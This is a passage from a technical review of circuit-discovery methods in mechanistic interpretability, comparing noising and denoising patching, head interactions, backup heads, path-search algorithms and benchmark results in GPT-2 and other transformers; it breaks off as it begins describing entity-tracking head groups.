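On the IOI task with random names, the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings was 0.51 in GPT-2 small but only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a similar drop on a task of completing a range of years, from 0.513 in GPT-2 small to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. On subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 small.

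These correlations count all heads equally, including those whose effects are close to zero and whose order means little. A low correlation therefore does not prove that the important heads change places. On the IOI task with random names, however, some of the most important heads do:

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
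| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.00 | +0.54 | +0.54 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | +0.37 | −1.25 | 144 | 144 |

The effects are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the ranks are out of 144 heads. The measured contribution of head 9.6 even changes sign. Restoring the head in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.09, but corrupting it in the clean run also raises the logit difference, by 0.47. Ranked by noising alone, this Name Mover would look like one of the most harmful heads in the model.

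The choice of corrupted prompt helps explain the pattern. The random-name prompt contains neither of the scored names, "Mary" and "John". A Name Mover's clean output favours "Mary" by itself, so restoring it has a large effect. A Duplicate Token head's clean output indicates only that a name has occurred before. Restoring it has little effect because the later heads have neither scored name to copy, so nearly all of the head's effect comes from interaction.

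Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction but can hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, none of the four Induction heads ranks in the top 26 by noising. With random names, one of them, head 5.5, ranks second. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than its average size.

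### Corrupting several heads together

When an experimenter corrupts several heads at once, the joint effect includes a further term for every combination of two or more of them. For a set of heads $C$, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$E(C) = \sum_{h \in C} E(h) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} X(T)$$

where $E$ is a noising effect and $X(T)$ is the cross-interaction among the heads in $T$. Three heads have 4 cross-interactions, ten have 1,013, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million.

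For two heads, the cross-interaction is $X(A, B) = E(A, B) - E(A) - E(B)$, the amount by which one head's effect changes when the other is corrupted. It is +1 if either head alone is enough and −1 if both are necessary. The signs are reversed for the single-head interaction, which compares a head's effect when everything else is clean with its effect when everything else is corrupted.

Testing every pair of heads may still miss an overlap. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the full task effect, corrupting one or two of them changes nothing, but corrupting all three removes the effect. The three-way cross-interaction then accounts for all of it.

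Two heads in series can have a cross-interaction even in a linear network, because they share paths. In the small linear network, corrupting A or B alone has an effect of −1, and corrupting both has an effect of −4. Their cross-interaction is −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, which is the negative of the effect of the one path through both heads (+2). In any linear network, adding the two single effects and subtracting the joint effect gives the total effect of all paths through both heads.

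The pairs in the IOI circuit fit this reading. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head had negative cross-interactions, the strongest being −0.50, between heads 5.5 and 8.6. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Negative Name Mover had positive cross-interactions, the strongest being +0.63, between heads 8.6 and 10.7. If the model were linear, the pathway from 5.5 through 8.6 would support the task by 0.50, and the pathway from 8.6 through 10.7 would oppose it by 0.63. GPT-2 small is not linear, so these are only rough estimates, but the signs fit what Wang and colleagues reported about the heads.

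Corrupting more heads can also have a smaller effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while corrupting only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. Corrupting only the circuit heads lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the two sets was about −2.5. The other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it toward the wrong one when the circuit is corrupted. The circuit's effect of 4.75 therefore cannot be a portion of the total 3.68. This result alone does not prove that the model is nonlinear here, since the two sets also share paths.

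### Backup heads and self-repair

When an experimenter removes one head, later components sometimes change their outputs and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are an example. A simple model shows how it affects path scores. Let the input $x$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Head A writes $x$ to the output, and a later head B writes whatever is missing:

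$$A = x, \qquad B = \max(0, x - A), \qquad Y = A + B$$

On the clean prompt, A writes 1 and B writes 0. Corrupting A makes B write 1, so the output does not change and A's noising effect is 0. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so its denoising effect is 1 and its interaction is −1. The three paths have these effects:

| Path | Noising | Denoising | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
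| Input → A → output | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Input → A → B → output | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Input → B → output | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Noising A corrupts both of its paths, and their effects cancel. The interaction arises because B cannot write a negative amount. If it could, $B = x - A$ would be −1 when A is restored in the corrupted run, and A would have no effect under either noising or denoising. So self-repair can come from the additive cancellation described earlier, without any interaction.

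Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as Backup Name Movers because of their effects on the logit difference after the Name Movers were removed. They found that four of these heads, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, also behave like Name Movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that all four have negative interactions. These four heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so a search based on noising can miss them.

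For three of these four heads, the noising effect hardly changed when Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted the Name Movers as well. We would expect a larger change if the heads did little while the Name Movers were working and more when they were not. The effect of the fourth head, 10.6, rose by 0.10. Some heads that are less like Name Movers responded more strongly. The effect of 10.2 grew from +0.05 to +0.31, and that of 11.2 changed from −0.36 to +0.24.

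A negative interaction therefore shows that a head adds less when the rest of the model is clean, but not which other heads are responsible. The studies disagree about which heads act as backups, perhaps partly because their methods differed. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects on the output and replaced the removed heads' activations with averages over many prompts, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured total effects and used values from individual prompts.

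MLPs can overlap too. On the task of completing a range of years, corrupting MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.37 and corrupting MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52, but corrupting both lowered it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the two separate drops combined. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take this difference as a sign that MLP 2 partly compensates for MLP 1. A path from MLP 1 through MLP 2 with a negative effect would also give a positive cross-interaction, even in a linear network. Patching only what MLP 1 sends to MLP 2 would help tell whether the two overlap or one works against the other.

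### The recanting witness

Medical researchers face a harder version of this problem because they cannot rerun a patient. Suppose a treatment affects an outcome directly and through two measurements, Z and M, and Z also affects M. There are four paths:

- Treatment → outcome
- Treatment → Z → outcome
- Treatment → M → outcome
- Treatment → Z → M → outcome

To measure the path through Z alone, Z must have its untreated value where it acts directly on the outcome and its treated value where it acts on M. The outcome under this arrangement is

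$$Y\big(t,\; Z(t'),\; M(t, Z(t))\big)$$

where $t$ means treated and $t'$ untreated. A patient has only one value of Z at a time, so no ordinary trial can produce this outcome. Causal inference calls Z a recanting witness, comparing it to someone who gives one account to the outcome and a different one to M. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, credit the idea to work published in 2005 by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl.

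Even with no unmeasured common causes, the data generally cannot separate the path through Z alone from the path through Z and M. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) therefore measures the two together as one composite pathway. With $K$ measurements in a fixed causal order, there are $2^K$ paths but the method estimates only $K + 1$ effects, so ten measurements give 1,024 paths and 11 estimated effects.

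Any head in a transformer could be a recanting witness, but path patching avoids the problem by sending the head's clean value to one receiver and its corrupted value to another. The experimenter must still choose which effect to measure. In the network where either path is enough, p has an effect of 0 or 1 depending on q, even though the experimenter can observe all four outputs.

### Recanting twins

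Statisticians have proposed a substitute for the path-specific effects they cannot estimate. The method replaces one of the two conflicting values of Z with a random draw, called the recanting twin, from other people with the same background characteristics and the required treatment status. The total effect then splits into one effect for each of the four paths and a remainder that can show whether Z plays both roles. Researchers can estimate all five from ordinary data.

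Le and colleagues compared these substitutes with the natural path-specific effects, which use each person's own values. They prove that the substitutes equal the natural effects if the outcome is linear in Z and M, with no interaction between Z and M. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove upper limits on the difference for each of the two affected paths, and a lower limit on the two differences combined. Researchers can calculate these limits from the data.

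There is no comparable guarantee for signs or rankings. Earlier work had shown that the signs agree if a path affects everyone in the same direction, but otherwise they can differ. For example, suppose the outcome is Z multiplied by M. The treatment raises Z by 3 in half the patients, who have M = 1, and lowers it by 1 in the rest, who have M = 5. The effects through Z alone are +3 and −5, which average −1. The twin method ignores which change in Z goes with which value of M, so it multiplies the average change in Z (+1) by the average of M (3) and gets +3.

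Le and colleagues used simulations to see how often the two kinds of effect disagree. In the four scenarios in their main text, the two kinds ranked the paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings, although the abstract gives the maximum as 56%. The two effects had different signs in 8.1% to 27.5% of settings for the path through Z alone, and in 18.4% to 36.7% for the path through Z and M. These figures depend on parameters that Le and colleagues did not base on any real application, so they do not show how common disagreement is in practice. In one of the scenarios where the signs often differed, the two effects were usually within 0.05 of each other.

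Disagreements became more common as the correlation between a person's treated and untreated values of Z became more negative. Nobody can observe that correlation in people, but it is easy to measure in a transformer because each prompt has a matched corrupted version. An experimenter can compute the natural effect directly, without a twin. Using activations from an unrelated prompt, or averaging them over many prompts, similarly breaks the match between clean and corrupted values and might also change an effect's sign.

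### Decompositions that depend on the order

Path effects sum to the task effect if we corrupt the paths one at a time, leave each one corrupted, and count the change at each step as that path's effect. This works because each step starts where the previous one ended. Kundu and colleagues do this with groups of paths, changing the direct effect first, then the paths through the first measurement, and so on. They point out that the decomposition is not unique, because a path's effect can depend on which other paths are active.

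In the two-path networks, the measured effect of each path depends on which is corrupted first. When either path is enough, corrupting p before q gives p an effect of 0 and q an effect of 1, and corrupting q first reverses the scores. When both are necessary, the path corrupted first gets the whole effect. In the self-repair example, corrupting the path through A and B before the path through B alone gives effects of −1 and +1, while the opposite order gives 0 and 0. An experimenter could therefore report two strong opposing paths or two paths with no effect, and both decompositions would be complete.

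A transformer's layers determine which heads can influence which others, but not the order in which to corrupt the paths between them. The Shapley value averages each path's effect over all possible orders, so researchers don't have to choose one. In a linear network, each path's effect is the same in every order.

### Using interactions to identify the structure

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to remove them. Epidemiologists already learn from interactions. In one study of stomach infections, for example, alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones. In a model, noising and denoising a head have nearly the same effect on a given pair of prompts if the interaction is small. A large interaction means that the head's importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Researchers still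 need to test groups of heads, because two heads can have a cross-interaction that does not show up in either head's own score.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies a component's incoming links by whether noising, denoising or both find them. An AND link belongs to a group in which every signal is necessary, an OR link to a group in which any one signal is enough, and an ADDER link to a group whose signals add up. Only noising finds AND links, only denoising finds OR links, and both find ADDER links.

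They tested this sorting on GPT-2 small and the IOI task by removing one or two links into the same component:

- For AND links, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one.
- For OR links, removing one had little effect.
- For ADDER links, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

The OR result partly follows from the sorting, which puts a link in that group only if noising alone has not found it. A stronger result is that, across three tasks, removing a whole circuit found by both methods damaged the model's performance more than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of links, as expected if noising misses backup routes. The two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's normal behaviour about equally well, so testing only that would not have revealed the missing links.

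In the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues examined, OR links into a component mostly came from heads with the same role, while AND links usually came from heads with different roles. This fits the idea that OR links are backups for each other and AND links are necessary partners. The number of links of each type is less informative because it varied with the search method. The classification can also mislabel ADDER links as AND if the noising search keeps many more links than the denoising search. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the same number of links from each search.

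The three categories also do not cover every relationship between heads. Negative Name Mover 10.7 has a noising effect of −1.25 in the intact model. Corrupting S-Inhibition head 8.6 shrinks this effect to −0.62. Corrupting the three Name Movers instead changes it to +0.27, so the head switches from opposing the task to supporting it.

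## How are the important paths found among so many?

Scoring every path is impractical even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 23 trillion paths through attention heads alone. At a million paths per second, scoring them all for one pair of prompts would take about nine months, or about 3,000 years if MLPs were included. Search methods therefore discard most paths without scoring them, and the important paths a method misses depend on how it chooses which ones to discard.

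### Working backwards from the output

Brunello and colleagues search for paths with IPE, which scores a path by passing a change along it from node to node. The search runs from the output to the input:

1. List every component that writes to the final residual stream, and score each one as a partial path that goes straight to the logits.
2. Discard the partial paths that score below a threshold.
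3. Extend each remaining path backwards by one link, to every component that could have sent it a signal, and score the longer paths.
4. Repeat, saving a path as complete when it reaches the input embedding.

IPE scores a partial path by changing the entire output of the path's first component and following the change to the logits. A forward search would be harder because a partial path that stops in the middle of the network can affect the logits through every route from that point on. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating that effect with derivatives, but the estimates were poor in the lower layers, where a forward search makes its first choices.

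The search assumes that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. Brunello and colleagues justify this by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence. But in a linear network, a partial path's score is the sum of all complete paths that end with it, so the score can be low even when some of those paths are strong, because they can cancel each other out.

The small linear network from the earlier sections has five paths, with effects of +9, −4, +1, +2 and −3. Head C outputs zero on both prompts, so the partial path from C to the output scores 0. Any threshold above zero discards this partial path, and with it the three paths through C (+1, +2 and −3). A search that ignores signs would still find the other two paths, +9 and −4. Their sum is 5, which equals the full task effect, so checking the total would not reveal the three missing paths.

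IPE's published search discards partial paths with negative scores, so it can miss longer paths that support the task. For example, an earlier head can support the IOI task by weakening Negative Name Mover 10.7, but the search discards the partial path from 10.7 to the logits before reaching that earlier head.

With a threshold of 0.0001, IPE found 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its links. Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the much larger number of possible links. The node figure is less impressive than it looks, because a search that returned every node would score 100%. Their comparison also excluded from the known circuit the Negative Name Movers, the heads that a search for positive effects is most likely to miss. Lowering the threshold finds more of the circuit, but the computation required grows exponentially.

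### IPE's benchmark results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and links that are meant to explain how it does a task. The benchmark corrupts everything outside the circuit $C$ and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* defines this as faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

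Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the task.

The benchmark calculates faithfulness for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarises the resulting curve with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A method scores well on CPR by finding the parts that help the model most, and on CMD by matching the model's behaviour, including the effects of parts that hinder it.

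Brunello and colleagues report these scores, each given as CPR / CMD:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Patching each link | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Derivative at one point | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| Derivatives averaged over several points | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
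| IPE, removal | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, replacement | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

On GPT-2 small, IPE with replacement did almost as well as patching each link. On Qwen-2.5, a newer model with half a billion parameters, both versions did only somewhat better than random. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few links, because Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more paths to explore.

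CPR and CMD must sometimes be measured on different circuits. A curve with an average height of 2.24 is at least 1.24 away from 1 on average, yet IPE's CMD on GPT-2 small is 0.02. The benchmark presumably selects the most positive links for CPR and the largest links of either sign for CMD.

The benchmark also does not accept path scores, so Brunello and colleagues gave each link the sum of the scores of all the paths they found through it. A good result therefore shows that the paths led to useful links, but not that the individual path scores were accurate.

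### Finding the strongest paths with a guarantee

Liu and colleagues' search method works even when contributions cancel. It works forwards from the input to find the $k$ paths with the largest contributions, ignoring sign. For each partial path, it computes an upper limit on the size of the contribution from any complete path that begins that way.

The search first works out the strongest way to continue from each node. At integration step $t$, let $J_{ji}(t)$ be the derivative of node $j$ with respect to node $i$ in the layer before. The largest possible product of derivatives from $i$ to the output is

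$$R_i(t) = \max_j |J_{ji}(t)|\, R_j(t)$$

with $R = 1$ at the output. If $v_t$ is the product along the partial path so far, including the change in the input and the weight of the step, then no complete path that extends it can contribute more than $\sum_t |v_t| R_i(t)$.

The search keeps all partial paths in a queue and always extends the one with the highest limit. A complete path enters the queue with its exact size. When a complete path reaches the front, no remaining path can be larger, because every limit left in the queue is at most that path's size.

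In the small linear network, the limits are 9 for the direct path, 4 for paths that start with A, and 3 for paths that start with B. The search returns the paths in the order +9, −4, −3, +2, +1. It finds all three paths through C because the limit depends on the strongest single continuation, not on the sum of the continuations.

Liu and colleagues tested the search on networks that classify handwritten digits. The largest was the 12-layer network mentioned earlier, with about $10^{28}$ paths. Finding its 100,000 strongest paths took 11 minutes on a laptop and used up to 80 GB of memory. The guarantee covers which paths the search returns but not how long it takes. If the limits are loose, the search may have to extend a huge number of partial paths.

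They have not run the search on a language model. For GPT-2 small, storing the derivatives between the neurons of just one pair of layers would take 2.5 TB. Searching for paths between whole heads would need less detail, but a tight limit would be harder to compute because each head contains many neurons.

Searching for paths directly works better than following the strongest components from layer to layer. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers, a search that followed the strongest links had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested to find all the top ones, and a search that followed the strongest neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many.

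Even a perfect list of the strongest paths can miss an important pathway if its effect is spread across many weak paths. If the 4,096 possible MLP routes through three heads of GPT-2 small each contribute 0.001, the pathway contributes about 4.1, but a single path with an effect of 0.01 would rank above each of them. IPE also misses the pathway if each path falls below its threshold.

### Pruning heads before path patching

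Researchers can also search with path patching. They first patch the path from each head to the output, then treat the heads with large effects as the new receivers and test the heads before them. In the small linear network, this search would also miss the paths through C, because patching C's link to the output has no effect.

The search is slow because each round tests many heads. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, speed it up by first pruning the heads that seem least relevant. The name stands for Accelerated Path Patching, and it combines two pruning methods. An existing method, FLAP, scores heads by their weights and activations. The new one, Contrastive FLAP, multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations:

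$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert_2$$

The new method gives a score of zero to any head that behaves identically on both prompts. Some of these heads still matter to the task, so Andersen and colleagues keep every head that either method selects. This removes 56% of the heads on average, and they then run path patching on the rest.

They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on five tasks. Pruning before the search reduced the computation by a factor of 2.45 to 14.87. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the faster search found 18 of the 21 heads that ordinary path patching found, plus one that it did not. The circuit from the faster search restored 82% of the model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was corrupted, compared with 97% for the circuit from ordinary path patching.

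The results were worse in GPT-2 large, where the faster search found only 48% of the heads in the IOI circuit. Most of the loss came from pruning, which kept only 53% of those heads, and path patching cannot recover a head that pruning has removed. The method also leaves out MLPs, so it tests only which heads belong to a route.

### Estimating link effects from derivatives

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every link at once instead of patching them one by one. For a link from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is

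$$E(u \to v) \approx \big(z_u^{\text{clean}} - z_u^{\text{corrupted}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_v}$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $x_v$ is the input of $v$. The first factor is how much the sender changes between the prompts, and the second is how strongly the model's output responds to a small change at the receiver. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, note that the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all links.

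The estimate can be badly wrong when the response is not linear. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the score for "Mary" is 6 higher than the score for "John" on the clean prompt. The softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 0.998. If a corrupted query makes the two scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the derivative at the clean prompt is only about 0.0025 per unit of score, so multiplying it by the change of 6 gives an estimated drop of 0.015. The method would miss almost all of this query link's effect.

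Averaging the derivative over several points between the clean and corrupted values largely fixes this, and it improved CPR on the IOI task in both models in the table. On Qwen-2.5, using a single derivative gave a CPR of 0.26, no better than the 0.28 for random links, and averaging raised it to 1.63.

The averaged version also beat patching each link on Qwen-2.5, even though patching measures a link's effect exactly. One possible reason is that patching measures each link's effect with all the others clean, which may not predict its effect when the benchmark corrupts many links together.

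Both versions score links, so the researcher still has to assemble them into routes, and a strong link may belong to a route other than the one of interest. Methods that score whole components give even less information about order. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces the logit of a chosen token back through the model in a single backward pass, without a corrupted prompt. Each component's score includes its influence through later layers but does not show which later heads carried that influence.

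Scoring links or components one at a time can also miss parts that back each other up. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for groups of components that matter together. To make the search practical, it replaces yes-or-no choices about where to intervene with adjustable amounts of intervention, which makes the problem continuous. The search returns a set of components, so a researcher would still need to measure the links between them.

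### Choosing links by their sign

After scoring the links, a researcher has to decide whether to keep any of the negative ones. Keeping only positive links gives a circuit that does the task well but leaves out the parts of the model that make the right answer less likely. Keeping the largest links of either sign should match the model more closely.

One entry in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on MIB, concentrated on this choice. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues started from averaged-derivative scores and found that some links were positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. They made three changes:

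- They recalculated the scores on many resamples of the data and dropped links whose sign was inconsistent.
- They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most positive links and filled the rest with the largest links of either sign.
- They selected the links with an optimisation method instead of adding the best remaining link each time.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives results for nine combinations of model and task. Compared with a standard averaged-derivative method, the entry's CPR was better in seven cases and worse in two. Its CMD was better in three cases, equal in three and worse in three. Most CMD differences were only 0.01, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, CMD rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

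These results suggest that choosing links by sign can help find a circuit that does the task well, but they are weak evidence that the circuit matches the model more closely. The published scores are for all three changes together, so they do not isolate the effect of how negative links are treated. Dropping links with inconsistent signs may also remove important parts of how the model works, since a link can help on some prompts and hinder on others.

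### Removing paths that serve other skills

Text that tests one skill usually involves others, so a search may return paths that have little to do with the tested skill. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove these paths in three steps.

They first split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts, including separate parts for each head and for what the MLP does with each head's output. An MLP's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses, so they add a compensation term for the difference:

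$$\text{MLP}(a + x) = \text{MLP}(a) + \text{MLP}(x) + \text{compensation}$$

They then find a circuit for each small group of texts using ACDC, an automated method that tests links one at a time, working backwards from the output, and removes those that barely affect the output.

The last step repeats the search on two altered versions of each text. The "background" version removes the target skill but keeps the rest of the context, and the "self" version tests what the model would predict from the last token alone, such as "Bacon" after "Francis". A path counts toward the skill only if it appears in the original text's circuit and in neither of the other two. Its score is the share of samples in which this happens:

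$$\text{Effect}(p) = \frac{\text{samples with } p \text{ in the original circuit only}}{\text{all samples}}$$

After removing a skill's paths, at most 8% of the model's predictions stayed the same, compared with 18% to 30% after removing 500 random paths. The paths clearly matter, but the test does not show that they are specific to one skill, because removing one skill's paths disrupted the other skills just as badly. Some of this disruption is expected, since complex skills may use the same paths as simpler ones.

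The score measures how often a path appears, not how much it changes the output. A weak path that appears in every sample outranks a strong one that appears in half of them, and a path that hinders the task can score as highly as one that helps. The filter removes any path that the skill shares with the background text, even if the skill depends on it. Because the skill paths leave out the compensation terms, they do not capture interactions between signals that enter the same MLP.

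### Different circuits that work equally well

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* challenges the idea that the circuit found by a successful search is the one the model uses. After finding one circuit in GPT-2, its method searches for alternatives with a penalty for reusing the same links. Each circuit has to do the task with every link outside it set to zero.

On the IOI task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 links. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 links, 4.1% of the links in either circuit. That is about twice the roughly 46 links that two random sets of the same sizes would share, though the paper describes the overlap as close to chance.

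The paper's results weaken its claim that both circuits support the task during normal operation. Removing all the links in the first circuit left most of the second in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Either the few links the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the model's other links are switched off.

Repeating the search 20 times without the penalty, from different random starting points, also gave very different circuits. Their accuracy averaged 99.95%, but of the 6,560 links that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them.

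Other search methods were sensitive to choices that should not matter. ACDC found different circuits just from testing the heads within each layer in a different order, and edge attribution patching found different links when only the names in the prompts changed. Searches were more consistent when circuits had to match the model's full set of output probabilities than when they only had to get the answer right, probably because many more circuits can pass the easier test.

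The smallest circuit in the paper is a single path of three links from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. By itself, it produced the right name 86.7% of the time. This is surprising because 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which normally lowers the right answer's score. A likely explanation is that with its query and key inputs set to zero, the head attends to all the names about equally and lowers the score of each. "John" appears twice, so its score falls further than that of "Mary".

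The full model does not need this path. Removing any one of the three links breaks the path, but accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher. Removing two of the links lowers accuracy to about 31%, but the path was already broken after the first removal, so the loss must come from other paths that use the same links. A path can therefore do the task by itself without being the reason the full model succeeds.

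## What have studies of ordered heads found in trained models?

Several 2026 studies describe trained models in terms of components that act in a fixed order. Their evidence varies in strength because they use different interventions and measures. Some results show only that changing one head changes another. Others also link the signal between two heads to the model's output, and a few show how much of the effect disappears when the later head is blocked.

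### How far one head moves another

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* examines a small transformer that separates jets produced by top quarks from other jets. The paper arranges six of the 16 heads in the model's main layers into three stages. Heads 0.1 and 0.2 are the sources, heads 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 are relays, and head 3.3 is the readout.

The arrows between the heads come from the unsigned path effects described earlier. For an earlier head $s$ and a later head $t$ with output $o_t$, the path effect is

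$$d(s \to t) = \lVert o_t(\text{corrupted, with } s \text{ clean}) - o_t(\text{corrupted}) \rVert_2$$

Head 0.1 moves the four later heads by 1.19 to 1.45, and head 0.2 moves them by 0.85 to 0.90. The relays move head 3.3 by 0.68 to 0.75. The 95% confidence intervals of these three groups do not overlap, so the ranking of the distances is reliable.

A large distance shows that a signal arrives, but not that it helps the task. If the later head's output moves by a vector $\Delta$, the model's score changes by roughly

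$$g \cdot \Delta = \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that output and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The path effect measures only $\lVert \Delta \rVert$. With a gradient of length 1, the largest distance in the paper, 1.45, could go with any change in the score from −1.45 to +1.45, including none at all. A distance is also never negative, so a confidence interval above zero does not show that the signal is useful.

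The distances do not separate direct signals from relayed ones either. When the experimenters restore head 0.1, the relays respond too, so the distance for head 3.3 includes any signal the relays pass on.

The signs of the paper's direct effects are hard to interpret. Each effect is the change in the logit difference (the score for "top quark" minus the score for "other") after restoring a head, divided by the clean run's logit difference minus the corrupted run's. The logit difference averaged 0.021 on clean jets and 0.089 on corrupted ones, so the denominator is −0.068. If the published scores are ratios of these averages, restoring head 0.1 (score +4.25) lowered the logit difference by about 0.29, and restoring head 1.1 (score −2.95) raised it by about 0.20.

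The clean average is also surprisingly close to zero. Near the end of the network, the logit difference averages about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for the others, so the test probably mixed both kinds. A lower score is correct for the other jets, so an average over both kinds cannot show whether a head helps. The signs stayed the same under a second corruption method, but that does not solve this problem.

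The evidence is better that the six heads matter as a set. With all the other heads switched off, the model had an AUC (the chance that it scores a random top jet above a random non-top jet) of 0.953. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and only 8 of 200 did as well as the chosen set. However, this test keeps or removes whole heads, so it can't check the proposed connections between them.

### Pairs of heads in deductive reasoning

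In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) scored pairs of heads by their effect on the model's output. They studied four language models that solve logic puzzles by writing out their reasoning. The models were least certain when deciding which premise to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

For each kind of decision, the researchers built pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant information, such as one fact or one rule. In another set, they changed the search order shown in the worked examples. They then patched single heads, giving those that mattered at the changed text a "read" label, such as Read Fact, and those that mattered just before the decision a label such as Select Premise.

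They then took the heads with the largest effects and scored each pair in two steps:

1. Run the clean prompt with the earlier head corrupted, and record the later head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt again, replace only the later head's output with the recorded one, and measure the probability of the right token.

In the sign convention used here, the effect for an earlier head $s$ and a later head $r$ is

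$$E(s \to r) = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean, with } r \text{ as in step 1})$$

Nguyen and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a pair that supports the task gets a negative score in their ranking.

They describe the procedure as path patching, but their formula does not freeze the other heads in the first step, so the score includes signals that reach the later head through other heads. In a linear network, the score equals the sum of all paths that pass through both heads. For the small linear network from the earlier sections, this is +2 for A and B, +3 for A and C, and −1 for B and C.

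A pair score is therefore evidence of the effect of a pathway through two named heads, but not of a longer chain. In that network, the path through A, B and C has an effect of +2, even though the score for its last two heads is −1. Preselecting heads can also exclude important pairs. C has no effect by itself, so a search that starts with the strongest single heads would never test the pairs that include it.

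Nguyen and colleagues also disabled the heads they had found. Accuracy fell sharply on two tests of deductive reasoning but only slightly on a test of general knowledge. This is good evidence that the heads matter to reasoning in particular, but disabling them removes every signal they send, so it does not test the links in the ranking.

### Groups of heads in entity tracking

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trace a longer chain. Their models read a list of what is in several boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They then have to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, path patching identified four groups of heads:

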